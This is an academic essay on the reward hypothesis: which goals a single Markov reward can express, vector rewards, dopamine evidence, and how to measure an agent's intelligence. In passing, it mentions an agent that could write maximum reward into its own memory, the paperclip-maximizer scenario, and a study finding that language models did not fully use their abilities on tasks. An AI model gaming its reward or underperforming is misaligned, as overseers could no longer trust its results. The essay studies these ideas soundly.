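The reward hypothesis makes a much broader claim than that drives can be combined. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals it covers. They treat a goal as a ranking of *histories*, which are records of everything an agent observes and does. The ranking also covers gambles, such as a coin toss between two histories. They then ask when a *Markov reward*, one that depends only on the latest step, can reproduce the ranking. The answer is that it can if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms:

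| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent prefers one of any two prospects or is indifferent between them | Being unable to compare justice with mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring apples to bananas, bananas to chocolate, and chocolate to apples |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better | Preferring an apple to a banana, but "banana or chocolate" to "apple or chocolate" on the same coin toss |
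| Continuity | If A is better than B, and B than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing even the smallest chance of death for any amount of extra food |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step | Valuing a left turn only after a right turn |

Under the last and least familiar axiom, putting the same step before two outcomes multiplies the difference in their value by a factor, γ. If a meal is worth 10 more than a snack and γ is 0.9 for a short walk, then a walk followed by a meal must be worth 9 more than a walk followed by a snack. γ can vary from step to step, always between 0 and 1, so the theorem covers both tasks that end and tasks that continue indefinitely.

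The other four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They already guarantee that each history h can have a score u(h), such that the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher expected score. The reward for a new step t can then be the change in the score:

r = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

This reward is a single number, but calculating it may require a record of the agent's whole past. Keramati and Gutkin's reward has the same form, with the score equal to minus the drive, but it can be calculated without that record because the body's present state contains everything relevant. The fifth axiom ensures that the latest step is enough to calculate the reward.

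The result also applies when the goal belongs to a designer rather than the agent. The histories then consist of what the designer observes, which may include things the agent can't see. The designer's objective must still satisfy the same axioms for one number to represent it.

Psychologists have found that people often violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that their theorem is about goals, and that people can behave inconsistently while pursuing a consistent goal. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it makes the reward hypothesis hard to test on animals, because researchers have to infer an animal's goals from its behaviour.

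### Tasks that need a memory

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues considered three ways a designer might specify a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent could take. For each kind of specification, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. One such task is to always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

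Suppose a robot goes back and forth between two rooms. It must turn left in one and right in the other, but the designer doesn't care which room gets which turn. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then left and right must each be an optimal choice in each room, because the reward for a turn can't depend on what the robot does in the other room. Turning left in both rooms is then optimal too, although the designer wanted to rule that out.

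A single reward is enough if the state includes the robot's last turn, because the robot can then be rewarded for every turn that differs from the last one. Bowling and colleagues describe later work by Abel's team that solves such cases by enlarging the state, and they show that the original task violates the fifth axiom.

Sometimes it is enough for a reward to rank every acceptable policy above the others, without making the acceptable ones equally good. Suppose the designer wants to rule out only the policy of turning right in both rooms. No Markov reward makes the other three policies equally good and this one worse, but a slightly higher reward for turning left in each room puts all three ahead of it.

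Abel and colleagues also consider policies that differ only in what the agent would do in a place it never reaches. No reward can rank one of these policies above another, but this is hardly a limitation, since they lead to the same events.

They then estimated how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no matching reward, and the proportion grew as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Designers don't choose tasks at random, so these results don't indicate how often the problem arises in practice. More usefully, the researchers provide efficient algorithms that either find a suitable reward or show that none exists. Learning that none exists could warn a designer that the state leaves out something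 important.

Some kinds of caution also require memory. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. Always adding 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward gives a total of exactly 1 every time. If the objective subtracts more than 2 for each unit of variance, the second policy is better, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers the first reward.

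### A limit on risk

Memory doesn't help with every goal. Suppose an animal can stay in its burrow, where it gets no food and faces no risk, or go out, where it gets 1 unit of food and faces a risk of 0.2. Its goal is to get as much food as possible while keeping its average risk at or below 0.1. If it goes out with probability p, it gets p units of food on average and faces an average risk of 0.2p. The best choice is therefore p = 0.5.

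Now suppose that the animal instead maximizes food minus λ times risk. Its expected reward is

p(1 − 0.2λ)

Going out every time is best if λ is less than 5, and staying in is best if λ is more than 5. At exactly 5, every mixture has an expected reward of zero, including going out every time, which breaks the limit. Changing the formula can't solve this, because the expected reward of a mixture is an average of the rewards of the two options, so it can't be higher than both.

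The goal violates two of the axioms. Staying in is better than always going out, because always going out exceeds the limit. But if we mix each option evenly with staying in, the ranking reverses, since going out half the time is allowed and brings more food. This reversal violates Independence. The even mixture is therefore better than staying in, which is better than always going out. Continuity requires some gamble between the even mixture and always going out to be exactly as good as staying in, but every such gamble exceeds the limit. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example with four possible histories.

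Hamidi and Deacon argue that animals' drives act as constraints, because body temperature, blood sugar and acidity all have lethal limits. An animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death below a set limit may do best by choosing at random. Ordinary reward maximization never requires random choice, because at least one of the best policies always takes the same action in a given state. They conclude that no single reward maximized on average can represent such a constrained goal. They also argue that evolution has no objective of the kind the axioms assume.

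In the burrow example, a large penalty for death only makes λ larger, so the animal stays in every time. The penalty works better if the reward for food depends on hunger. Suppose food gives a reward of 2 to an animal that didn't eat yesterday and 0 to one that did, and the risk of each trip subtracts 5 × 0.2 = 1. The net reward for going out is then 1 when the animal is hungry and −1 when it is full. The animal therefore goes out every other day, for an average daily risk of 0.1, without choosing at random.

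The hunger-based reward reproduces the behaviour but not the goal. If predators become more common and the risk of a trip rises to 0.25, an animal that keeps to its risk budget must cut back to 40% of days. The animal with the hunger-based reward still gains 2 − 1.25 = 0.75 from each trip when hungry, so it keeps going out every other day, and its average risk rises to 0.125.

A reward that depends on history can also handle this change. Suppose the animal keeps a running total of the risk it has taken, with a limit of 1 over ten days. It earns 1 for each unit of food and loses 10 the first time it exceeds the limit. Exceeding it is never worthwhile, because the animal can't get more than 10 units of food in ten days. The animal makes five trips when each has a risk of 0.2 and four when each has a risk of 0.25, as the risk budget requires.

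The two goals differ even when there is only one day. A limit of 0.1 on the total risk actually taken prevents the animal from going out, whereas a limit on average risk allows it to decide by tossing a coin. But an animal that goes out because of a coin toss faces the same danger as one that goes out without tossing a coin. Lethal limits likewise apply to an animal's actual temperature, not to the average of its possible temperatures.

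Hamidi and Deacon are therefore right that no single reward can express a limit on average risk, but the existence of lethal limits doesn't show that animals have such a goal. Better evidence would be animals that choose at random between foraging and hiding when their bodies and surroundings are the same, and forage less often as the danger increases. An absolute refusal to risk death would also violate Continuity, but such an animal could never leave its burrow for extra food, so a large but finite penalty for death seems more realistic.

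### The case for vector rewards

In a response to *Reward is enough*, Vamplew and colleagues accept that maximizing one number can produce knowledge, learning and imitation, but not that it can produce every other ability Silver and colleagues list. They think an agent should receive a separate reward for each objective and use a *utility function* to decide how to trade off the objectives.

One argument for using a list of rewards is that it can directly represent strict priorities. For example, an agent might put safety first and consider food only when two options are equally safe. A single reward can't guarantee this with any finite weight on safety, because a large enough amount of food would outweigh a small enough risk. More generally, Miura proved in 2022 that vector Markov rewards can express strictly more tasks than scalar ones. Bowling and colleagues point out that each of the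 extra tasks violates at least one of their axioms, so how much this advantage matters depends on whether those axioms are reasonable.

Another argument for separate rewards is that they make it easier to adapt. Suppose the can-collecting robot earns 1 per can and loses 1 per unit of energy. A reward of 1 could mean one can and no energy, or three cans and two units of energy. If the penalty for energy doubles, a robot that has seen only the combined rewards can't work out which habits now lose more reward than they earn. It could switch to a better policy almost at once if it had learned separately how many cans each policy collects and how much energy each uses.

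Silver and colleagues have a good reply. The robot can observe its cans and energy use without receiving a separate reward for each. If prices often change, learning to predict each quantity would increase its total reward, so prediction would be one more ability that serves reward maximization, as their hypothesis says. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent could in theory develop such abilities, but expect it to be more practical for designers to build them in. That may be good engineering advice, but it isn't evidence that one reward is insufficient.

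The same reply applies to much of their argument about language. They give the example of an agent that wants to persuade another agent while keeping its trust, and argue that such sophisticated language is far more likely to come from several objectives. But losing trust reduces what the agent can achieve later, so a single return could represent the conflict.

The two sides also disagree about which approach is more general. Silver and colleagues regard learning with several objectives as a special case, whereas Vamplew and colleagues argue that a single reward is a vector of length one. The answer depends on when the agent applies its utility function. Suppose its utility is the smaller of its amounts of food and water, and a coin toss gives it either 10 units of food and no water or 10 units of water and no food. Averaging the amounts first gives 5 of each and a utility of 5, but calculating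 the utility of each outcome first gives 0 for both, so the average utility is 0.

An animal gets only one of these results, so it will lack either food or water, and the second calculation makes more sense for it. A single reward with enough memory can represent that calculation. The first calculation can make sense for a company with a thousand robots, which could send half of them for each resource and share what they collect. A limit on average risk can also be reasonable across a fleet. The extra generality of vector rewards therefore matters to some designers, but this doesn't establish that an individual animal needs them.

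Vamplew and colleagues also object to a single reward on practical grounds. Silver and colleagues suggest that even a reward of 1 for each round pebble collected could lead to general intelligence, because collecting ever more pebbles might require tools, vehicles and a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the thought experiment of a superintelligent machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. They argue that separate objectives would make it easier for people to specify what they want, see which trade-off an agent made, and correct it. These advantages would hold even if a single reward could express the same goal in principle.

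### Agents made of competing modules

Keeping drives separate might also help an agent learn. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, using a grid world with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner. Each of the agent's four internal levels started at 0.5, had a setpoint of 5 and fell by 0.004 per step. The agent had a single life of 30,000 steps to learn to keep them steady.

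One agent used a single neural network and a single reward, the fall in Keramati and Gutkin's combined drive. The modular agent had four smaller networks, each with a reward based on one of the levels. Each network estimated the value of every possible move, and the agent chose a move by adding the four estimates for each. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, and the researchers had tuned the discount factor for the single-network agent.

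The single-network agent did better the longer it spent trying random moves at the start, up to the 10,000 steps tested. The modular agent did at least as well as the best single-network agents even when only about 1% of its moves were random from the start. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that this is because each module learns from moves made to meet the other modules' needs. When the agent goes to get water, for example, the food module also learns about places it would not have led the agent to.

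Halfway through each agent's life, the researchers fixed one of its four levels at 20, far above the setpoint, where the agent could not change it. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, but the single-network agent got worse at controlling them and did not clearly recover.

This second result may have more to do with the reward formula than with having only one reward. The combined drive was the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the deviations. When all other levels are at their setpoints, correcting a deviation of 2 gives a reward of √(2⁴) = 4. When another level is stuck 15 units too high, the same correction gives only √(15⁴ + 2⁴) − 15², or about 0.036. The single-network agent therefore lost nearly all its incentive to look after the other needs, while the module responsible for the corrected level still received 4. A single reward based on the sum of the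 squared deviations would also have stayed at 4, so comparing the modular agent with one trained on that reward would better test whether the modules themselves make an agent more robust.

A longer paper from the same project, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports that modular agents also coped better with changing environments and with a growing number of needs. Hamidi and Deacon cite both papers in support of keeping objectives separate. The simulations are good evidence that separating objectives can make learning easier, but they don't show that the objectives can't be combined. The modular agent in the 2022 experiment still added up the values for its separate objectives before it moved, though at a later stage.

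### What dopamine reveals

The idea that brains use a single reward owes much to a 1997 paper by Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague on dopamine neurons in monkeys. Many of these neurons fired more after an unexpected reward, didn't respond to a fully expected one, and fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive. The prediction error in reinforcement learning behaves the same way. But only 55 to 80% of the recorded neurons fitted this pattern, as Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) point out in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*. Researchers have since found that dopamine neurons differ in their genes, their targets and their activity.

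Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues measured dopamine in four brain regions at once in seven thirsty mice (*Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, 2026). The mice had learned that a tone predicted water. When the water didn't come, dopamine fell in the dorsal striatum and the nucleus accumbens, as the standard theory predicts, but rose in the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala. An unpleasant puff of air raised dopamine in all four regions. Dopamine fell for both the air puff and the missing water at only 4 of 50 recording sites.

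The researchers explain the pattern as a mixture of two signals, one for prediction error and one for an event's physical intensity, with the second counting for more in the prefrontal cortex and amygdala. Dopamine can also respond to events with no reward value. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine in two regions of the rat striatum tracked errors in predicting both neutral cues and reward. Such findings count against the idea that dopamine always carries one uniform reward prediction error.

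Differences between neurons' prediction errors don't show that the brain has several rewards, because a prediction error also depends on the prediction. If an animal receives a reward of 1, and one neuron's inputs predicted 0.2 while another's predicted 0.7, their errors are 0.8 and 0.3, although the reward is the same. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* describes a model in which different dopamine neurons base their predictions on different features of the situation. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* similarly finds that dopamine in one part of the striatum reflects a prediction based on only some of the available information. The feature-based model is compatible with a single reward, although Hamidi and Deacon cite it as a challenge to one.

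A uniform dopamine signal would not prove that there is only one reward. Vamplew and colleagues stress that dopamine seems to signal errors in predicting reward, not reward itself, and that the brain could use such errors to learn about many separate objectives. Dudhabhate and Costa describe some recent theories in which several value functions run in parallel.

In the experiment by Mamaligas and colleagues, most of the recorded neurons responded to both the food tone and the water tone, which suggests at least some convergence. But a neuron can respond to both tones without putting food and water on a common scale. A more direct test would be to give an animal less food and more water than it expected at the same time. If the brain combines them into one reward, the two surprises should be able to cancel out. If it keeps them separate, some neurons should signal a loss while others signal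 a gain.

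## Whose reward should measure an agent's intelligence

A measure of intelligence based on reward could use the reward an environment gives, the reward the agent learns from, or the reward its designer would give. These can differ greatly for the same agent, so the choice affects which agents look intelligent.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

The best-known measure counts reward from the environment. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the informal idea that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turn it into a formula:

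Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, described by its probability of taking each action after any given history, and μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. Because the total is capped, the formula needs no discount factor.

K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An expected reward of 0.8 in a 10-bit environment adds about 0.0008 to the agent's score, while the same reward in a 20-bit environment adds less than a millionth. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a low score because chess has a small weight and the machine fails at almost everything else.

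The weights express Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Legg and Hutter note that an intelligent person continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. The weights also depend on the language the programs are written in, so a different language can change the ranking of two agents. No program can calculate K in general, so the formula is a definition and not a usable test. Legg and Veness worked on a practical version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

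### Why the environment pays

Legg and Hutter needed a way to give a goal to any agent, including one without language. A reward signal from the environment does this, much as an animal trainer uses treats. The animal always wants treats, and the trainer decides which trick earns them.

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that reward is not built into the universe, and that people interpret events internally, as when they feel pain on touching something hot. But if an agent had complete control over its reward, it could give itself the maximum forever, and the framework would become "meaningless". They suggest that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. This system is similar to the critic in Singh and colleagues' second diagram. For simplicity, Legg and Hutter treat the goal system as part of the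 environment.

They are concerned with whether an agent controls its reward, not with where the reward is computed. A thirsty rat's brain computes the reward for water, but the rat still has to find water to get that reward. Even when an agent can't control its own reward, that reward can be a poor measure of its intelligence.

### Three birds and three rankings

Suppose three of Singh and colleagues' birds, which search three corridors for a hidden worm, use the same method of learning and planning, and each lives for 10,000 steps. The first receives a reward of 1 for each worm, which is also the designer's objective. The second receives the reward that Singh and colleagues' search selected, which is mostly for actions the bird hasn't taken recently. The third receives 1 at every step, whatever it does, so it values every plan equally and moves at random.

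| Bird's reward | Worms eaten | Total internal reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each worm | 1 | 1 |
| Selected reward | 409 | About 9,000 |
| Constant reward of 1 | 61 | 10,000 |

The worm counts are Singh and colleagues' averages, and the count for the constant reward is their result for the random bird. The internal total for the selected reward is an estimate that assumes the bird's recency term averages 0.9. The bird then earns 0.989 × 0.9 × 10,000 ≈ 8,900 for recency, plus 0.147 × 409 ≈ 60 for worms.

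The bird with the constant reward ranks first if we judge agents by internal reward. It would get the same 10,000 if it stood in a corner all its life, so its score is perfect whatever it does. Legg and Hutter describe a similar environment, which always gives the maximum reward and so makes every policy optimal. That environment doesn't change how agents rank in their measure, because it adds the same amount to every agent's score. But an agent with a constant internal reward would get a perfect internal score in every environment.

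The internal totals aren't comparable. If the designer set the first bird's reward for each worm to 20,000 instead of 1, the bird would make the same choices, but its total would rise to 20,000 and put it in first place. A bird's internal total is therefore weak evidence of its ability unless something fixes the scale.

The designer's objective avoids both problems, since a worm counts the same for every agent. By this measure, the bird with the selected reward scores several hundred times higher than the bird that ate one worm. But the two birds learn and plan in exactly the same way, so the difference comes entirely from the reward function. The worm count measures how well the learner and its reward work together, which is what a designer needs to know, but it doesn't measure the learner alone.

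A designer who wanted to protect the worms could also reverse the result by scoring each bird on how few it eats. The best forager would then come last, and the bird that kept returning to an empty corridor would come first. An agent can thus score badly because it is good at something the designer doesn't want.

Legg and Hutter's formula is less arbitrary because it includes both designers' rewards. Some of its environments reward eating worms and others reward leaving them alone, and both kinds can have similar complexity. The formula also doesn't restrict how an agent works inside, so an agent may have any internal reward. But an agent that pursues the same end whatever the environment rewards will gain in some environments and lose in others. To score highly, it has to learn what earns reward and adapt. The measure therefore combines competence with a tendency to pursue whatever goal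 the environment sets.

### Putting scores on a common scale

One way to fix the scale is to compare what an agent achieves with what it could have achieved. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, use the formula

(return achieved − return from random actions) / (best attainable return − return from random actions)

An agent that acts at random scores 0, and one that does as well as possible scores 1. Multiplying every reward by 20,000 does not change the scores, because the factor cancels out.

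We can apply this to the worm counts by treating the result of the agent that remembers which corridors it has checked as the best attainable. At the rate Sorg and colleagues measured, that agent would eat about 1,150 worms in 10,000 steps. The bird with the selected reward then scores (409 − 61)/(1,150 − 61) ≈ 0.32, the bird with the constant reward scores 0, and the bird rewarded only for worms scores −0.06.

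If we apply the formula to the constant internal reward instead, the numerator and denominator are both 10,000 − 10,000, and the score is 0/0. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such reward functions "trivial", because every policy does equally well under them. An undefined score is more appropriate than a perfect one, since the bird had no opportunity to succeed or fail.

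But a common scale doesn't make the goals equally hard. A bird rewarded only for standing still can score 1 by doing nothing, while a brilliant chess player that loses some games scores less. An internal score therefore favours agents with easy goals, even when it is normalized. Testing every agent on many assigned goals avoids this.

Everitt and colleagues intend their score to separate ability from effort, not to measure intelligence. They define "best attainable" as the best the agent could do with its existing abilities, so a weak agent that does its best can score 1. In one of their tasks, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure it as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10%. The researchers separately tested how accurately the model could estimate a single block's height, then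 simulated the towers it would build if it took the same care over every block.

The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities on every task. All of them took fewer measurements when they had to build a tower than when they only had to estimate a height. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use, and the models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it did better but still fell well short of what it could do.

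These results don't necessarily mean that the models lacked motivation. Everitt and colleagues measured performance only on the goal they had assigned, and the models might also have learned in training to finish quickly or keep their answers short. A low score can also come from failing to combine abilities, although the models' written reasoning suggests that they nearly always understood how to do the task. The bird rewarded only for worms clearly doesn't lack effort, since it always follows its model's plan for getting food. It scores low because the model is wrong.

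### Comparing people with machines

An assigned reward can test an agent's intelligence only if the agent wants the reward. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, argues that this makes reward a poor basis for comparing people with AI systems. Suppose a person and an AI system both play a puzzle game for points. The system's designers probably built it to maximize its score, while the person may give up some points to have more fun. The points are an external reward, and they matter more to the system than to the person. An internal reward would reflect what each player wants. Researchers can read a program's internal reward from its memory, but they can't easily measure a person's, and they have no way to compare the two.

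The problem with internal reward is worse than Chen suggests. Even with a perfect brain scanner, we couldn't compare the person's reward with the program's, because the two would still be on different scales. We know every internal reward the three birds receive, and we still can't tell from their totals which bird is more capable.

The problem with external reward seems more manageable. It also arises between people, as Chen notes, since a child who dislikes marshmallows won't work hard for one. Experimenters can choose a different reward for each subject and check how much work the subject will do to get it. This is imperfect because the same work may be harder for a person than for a machine, but it can rule out subjects who don't care about the result.

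Chen also claims that defining intelligence as maximizing external reward overvalues greedy agents. Chen's example is the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat a treat at once or wait and get more. Chen argues that under this definition, a greedy agent would always count as more intelligent because it maximizes its reward "at every stage".

This confuses the next reward with the return, which adds up rewards over time. Suppose a child can have one marshmallow now or two after five steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, waiting is better because it is worth 2 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 1.18, compared with 1 for eating at once. With a seven-step wait, it would be worth only 0.96. A steep enough discount can therefore make impatience optimal, but the definition doesn't favour impatience in general.

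Legg and Hutter had already given an example in which acting greedily lowers an agent's score. An agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it slides down on the next step and receives 16 times what resting would have earned on that step. The rewards halve at every step, which keeps the total below 1. An agent that looks only at the next reward rests forever, while one that looks two steps ahead climbs each time it reaches the bottom and earns more than five times as much in total.

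Chen anticipates the reply that a test could count reward at the end, and objects that a good result might then be due to luck, since the child might have waited by mistake. This is a fair objection to a single test, but Legg and Hutter's measure uses expected reward in many environments. They give the example of a questioner who offers someone one $10 note after another but will shoot the person for accepting the thirteenth. Someone who doesn't understand that accepting earns money might refuse it and survive. The same habit would make them miss out on money in the many simpler games where accepting is safe.

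Chen prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions. But someone still has to decide what counts as a benefit, so this definition also needs a standard of success.

### Scoring an agent inside its world

A measure can score an agent without sending it a reward. In Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), a *utility function* scores what becomes of the agent, and the agent needn't have any information about that function.

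Their starting point is that real agents are part of the world. Legg and Hutter's agent is outside its environment, which can't damage it or limit its thinking time. An agent built to maximize their measure exactly would compute forever without acting. Orseau and Ring instead treat the agent as a program that the environment itself runs and can change. A designer chooses only the initial program, up to a maximum length, and the value of what follows is

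V(history so far) = Σ ρ(next state | history so far) × [γₜ u(new history) + V(new history)]

The sum covers every state the agent could be in next. ρ is the probability of each state, u is the utility of the history up to that point, and γₜ is the weight on step t. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a *cellular automaton*, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a pattern of cells, and part of the pattern is its "heart". Utility is 1 at every step while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Other moving patterns may hit the heart, so a good agent may have to learn to avoid them. It could do so with an internal reward for dodging or with no reward at all. They note that the utility function need not be represented anywhere in the agent.

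For the birds, the internal reward would then be part of the initial program. A constant reward earns no credit, and a selected one helps only through the bird's behavior. The measure also accounts for computation time, since a bird that thinks for too long may miss its meal. But the designer must choose the utility function carefully. If it read the reward from the agent's own memory, an agent that could write the maximum there would get a perfect score, much as with the delusion box.

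This is the designer's objective in a more realistic setting, so it doesn't settle whose objective to use. Orseau and Ring mention another possible utility, the number of live cells on the whole grid. A program that protects its heart well might score badly on that measure.

The result also depends heavily on ρ. Once an environment can read an agent's code, it can give that agent a reward of 0 forever and every other agent a reward of 1. Orseau and Ring conclude that no reinforcement learner can do as well as every other agent in all environments. Ranking agents therefore requires a judgement about which environments are likely, and they admit that they "greatly lack insight into" ρ. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that their framework gives no way to calculate ρ and so can't be the basis for building such agents.

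### Why behaviour doesn't reveal the goal

Perhaps an observer could infer an agent's goal and score the agent by it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons why many reward functions fit the same behaviour, even when the agent behaves optimally.

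A constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits anything an agent does, and no number of experiments can rule it out. An agent also behaves the same way if its designer multiplies all its rewards by a positive number or adds the same amount to each. Amin and Singh consider this a matter of units, like dollars and cents, and suggest rescaling every reward function to run from 0 to 1. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

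The remaining reason is too little evidence. If a bird always goes to a corner that contains both a worm and a warm lamp, an observer can't tell which one it wants. The observer could find out by moving the lamp. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely redesign the environment needs only a small number of such tests to identify the reward function, apart from its units.

Later work reached similar conclusions. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) finds that observing a single task is never enough to identify an agent's rewards. In its setup, the experimenter adds known rewards to the agent's own, and observing every possible task leaves only a constant added to every reward undetermined. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that one agent's behaviour is consistent with any value function, which is why potential-based shaping can change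 rewards without changing the best policy. In some cases, observing a second agent with the same rewards but a different discount rate reduces this ambiguity to a constant.

Adding such a constant to every reward does not change behaviour but can greatly change the total. Adding 1 to each of the first bird's rewards would raise its internal score from 1 to about 10,001. Comparing the bird's return with that of random action and the best attainable return would cancel the constant, since it appears in every term of that formula.

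Real agents also don't behave optimally, which is a harder problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer can't uniquely divide behaviour into a reward function and a way of planning for it. The bird that keeps returning to an empty corridor might want worms and have a bad model, or it might like empty corridors and plan perfectly. Observing it in more environments doesn't solve this, and neither does choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions that don't come from behaviour alone.

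Measuring an agent's intelligence by an inferred goal is circular. An observer has to know how competent the agent is to infer what it wants, but has to know what it wants to judge its competence. Assuming that every agent is optimal would avoid this problem, but it would make them all equally intelligent.

### Measuring how goal-directed an agent looks

A more modest question is how well a given goal explains an agent's behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) answer it with *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). They predict the agent's actions by assuming that it pursues the goal with some degree of competence and otherwise acts as randomly as possible. MEG measures how much better these predictions are than random guesses, using the degree of competence that predicts best.

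Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and moves toward a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, for an average log score of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Guessing at random scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69.

MEG avoids the problems that internal scores had in the bird example. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the MEG, and a constant reward gives a MEG of 0 because it doesn't help predict what the agent does. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as predictable.

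MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. MEG fell as the agent acted at random more often. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, even though the agent still behaved optimally. This is because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. MEG therefore measures the evidence that an agent pursues a goal, not how intelligently it pursues it.

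The result also depends on which goals the observer considers possible. If these include performing particular actions, any agent that never acts at random gets the maximum score, because its goal could be to do exactly what it did. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems too strong for MEG, since two observers who agree on the possible goals and the environment will calculate the same number, although they may have no objective way to agree on the goals.

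An experiment with a language model shows how hard this can be in practice. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, find its way to a goal square on a grid. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. A third layout had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them, and the model collected the key in 67% of runs.

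The detours were partly successes if the model had acquired a weak preference for keys, but errors if it was only trying to reach the goal and wrongly treated a key as useful.

Arghal and colleagues therefore also looked inside the model. In tests on grids without keys, they trained small programs to read the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the grid, including approximate positions for the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so some moves that were wrong on the real grid may have been sensible given the model's representation of it. Such evidence can help distinguish a mistaken belief from an unusual goal, but the map does not show how much the model values the things on it.

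## Whether internal reward supports or undermines the definition of intelligence

An agent's internal reward can explain why the agent has intelligent abilities even if the reward is a poor measure of its intelligence. The reward-is-enough hypothesis offers such an explanation, starting from McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Work on internal reward supports the hypothesis by using reward to explain behaviour such as play, which once seemed to need a different explanation. The same work also poses a problem for the hypothesis, because it shows how much depends on which reward an agent has and where that reward came from.

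### Curiosity without a second principle

If solving puzzles is itself rewarding to a monkey, the monkey is maximizing reward even when it spends hours on a puzzle instead of looking for food. The same learning process can then explain why it eats and why it plays, without adding curiosity as a second principle of intelligence alongside reward.

The optimal reward framework also explains why play would be rewarding. The agents in the boxes experiment got a reward for opening empty boxes because agents with that reward ate more later in life. Silver and colleagues draw on this work and suggest that selection for reproductive success may explain the brain a baby is born with, while learning from an intrinsic reward may explain how it develops into an adult brain. In a footnote, they add that an agent's internal reward may differ from the design goal, as long as it serves that goal.

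This explanation could become empty if we are free to invent a reward for each behaviour, because we could then describe even a person who counts blades of grass all day as a reward maximizer. Brown made a similar complaint about psychologists who inferred a curiosity drive from the exploring it was meant to explain. The optimal reward framework avoids this circularity in simulations because the researcher specifies the agent, the environments and the fitness function before the search determines the reward. The case is weaker for animals because nobody knows enough about ancestral environments, or about the brains that evolution could have produced, to calculate which rewards selection should have favoured.

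### Pebbles and worms

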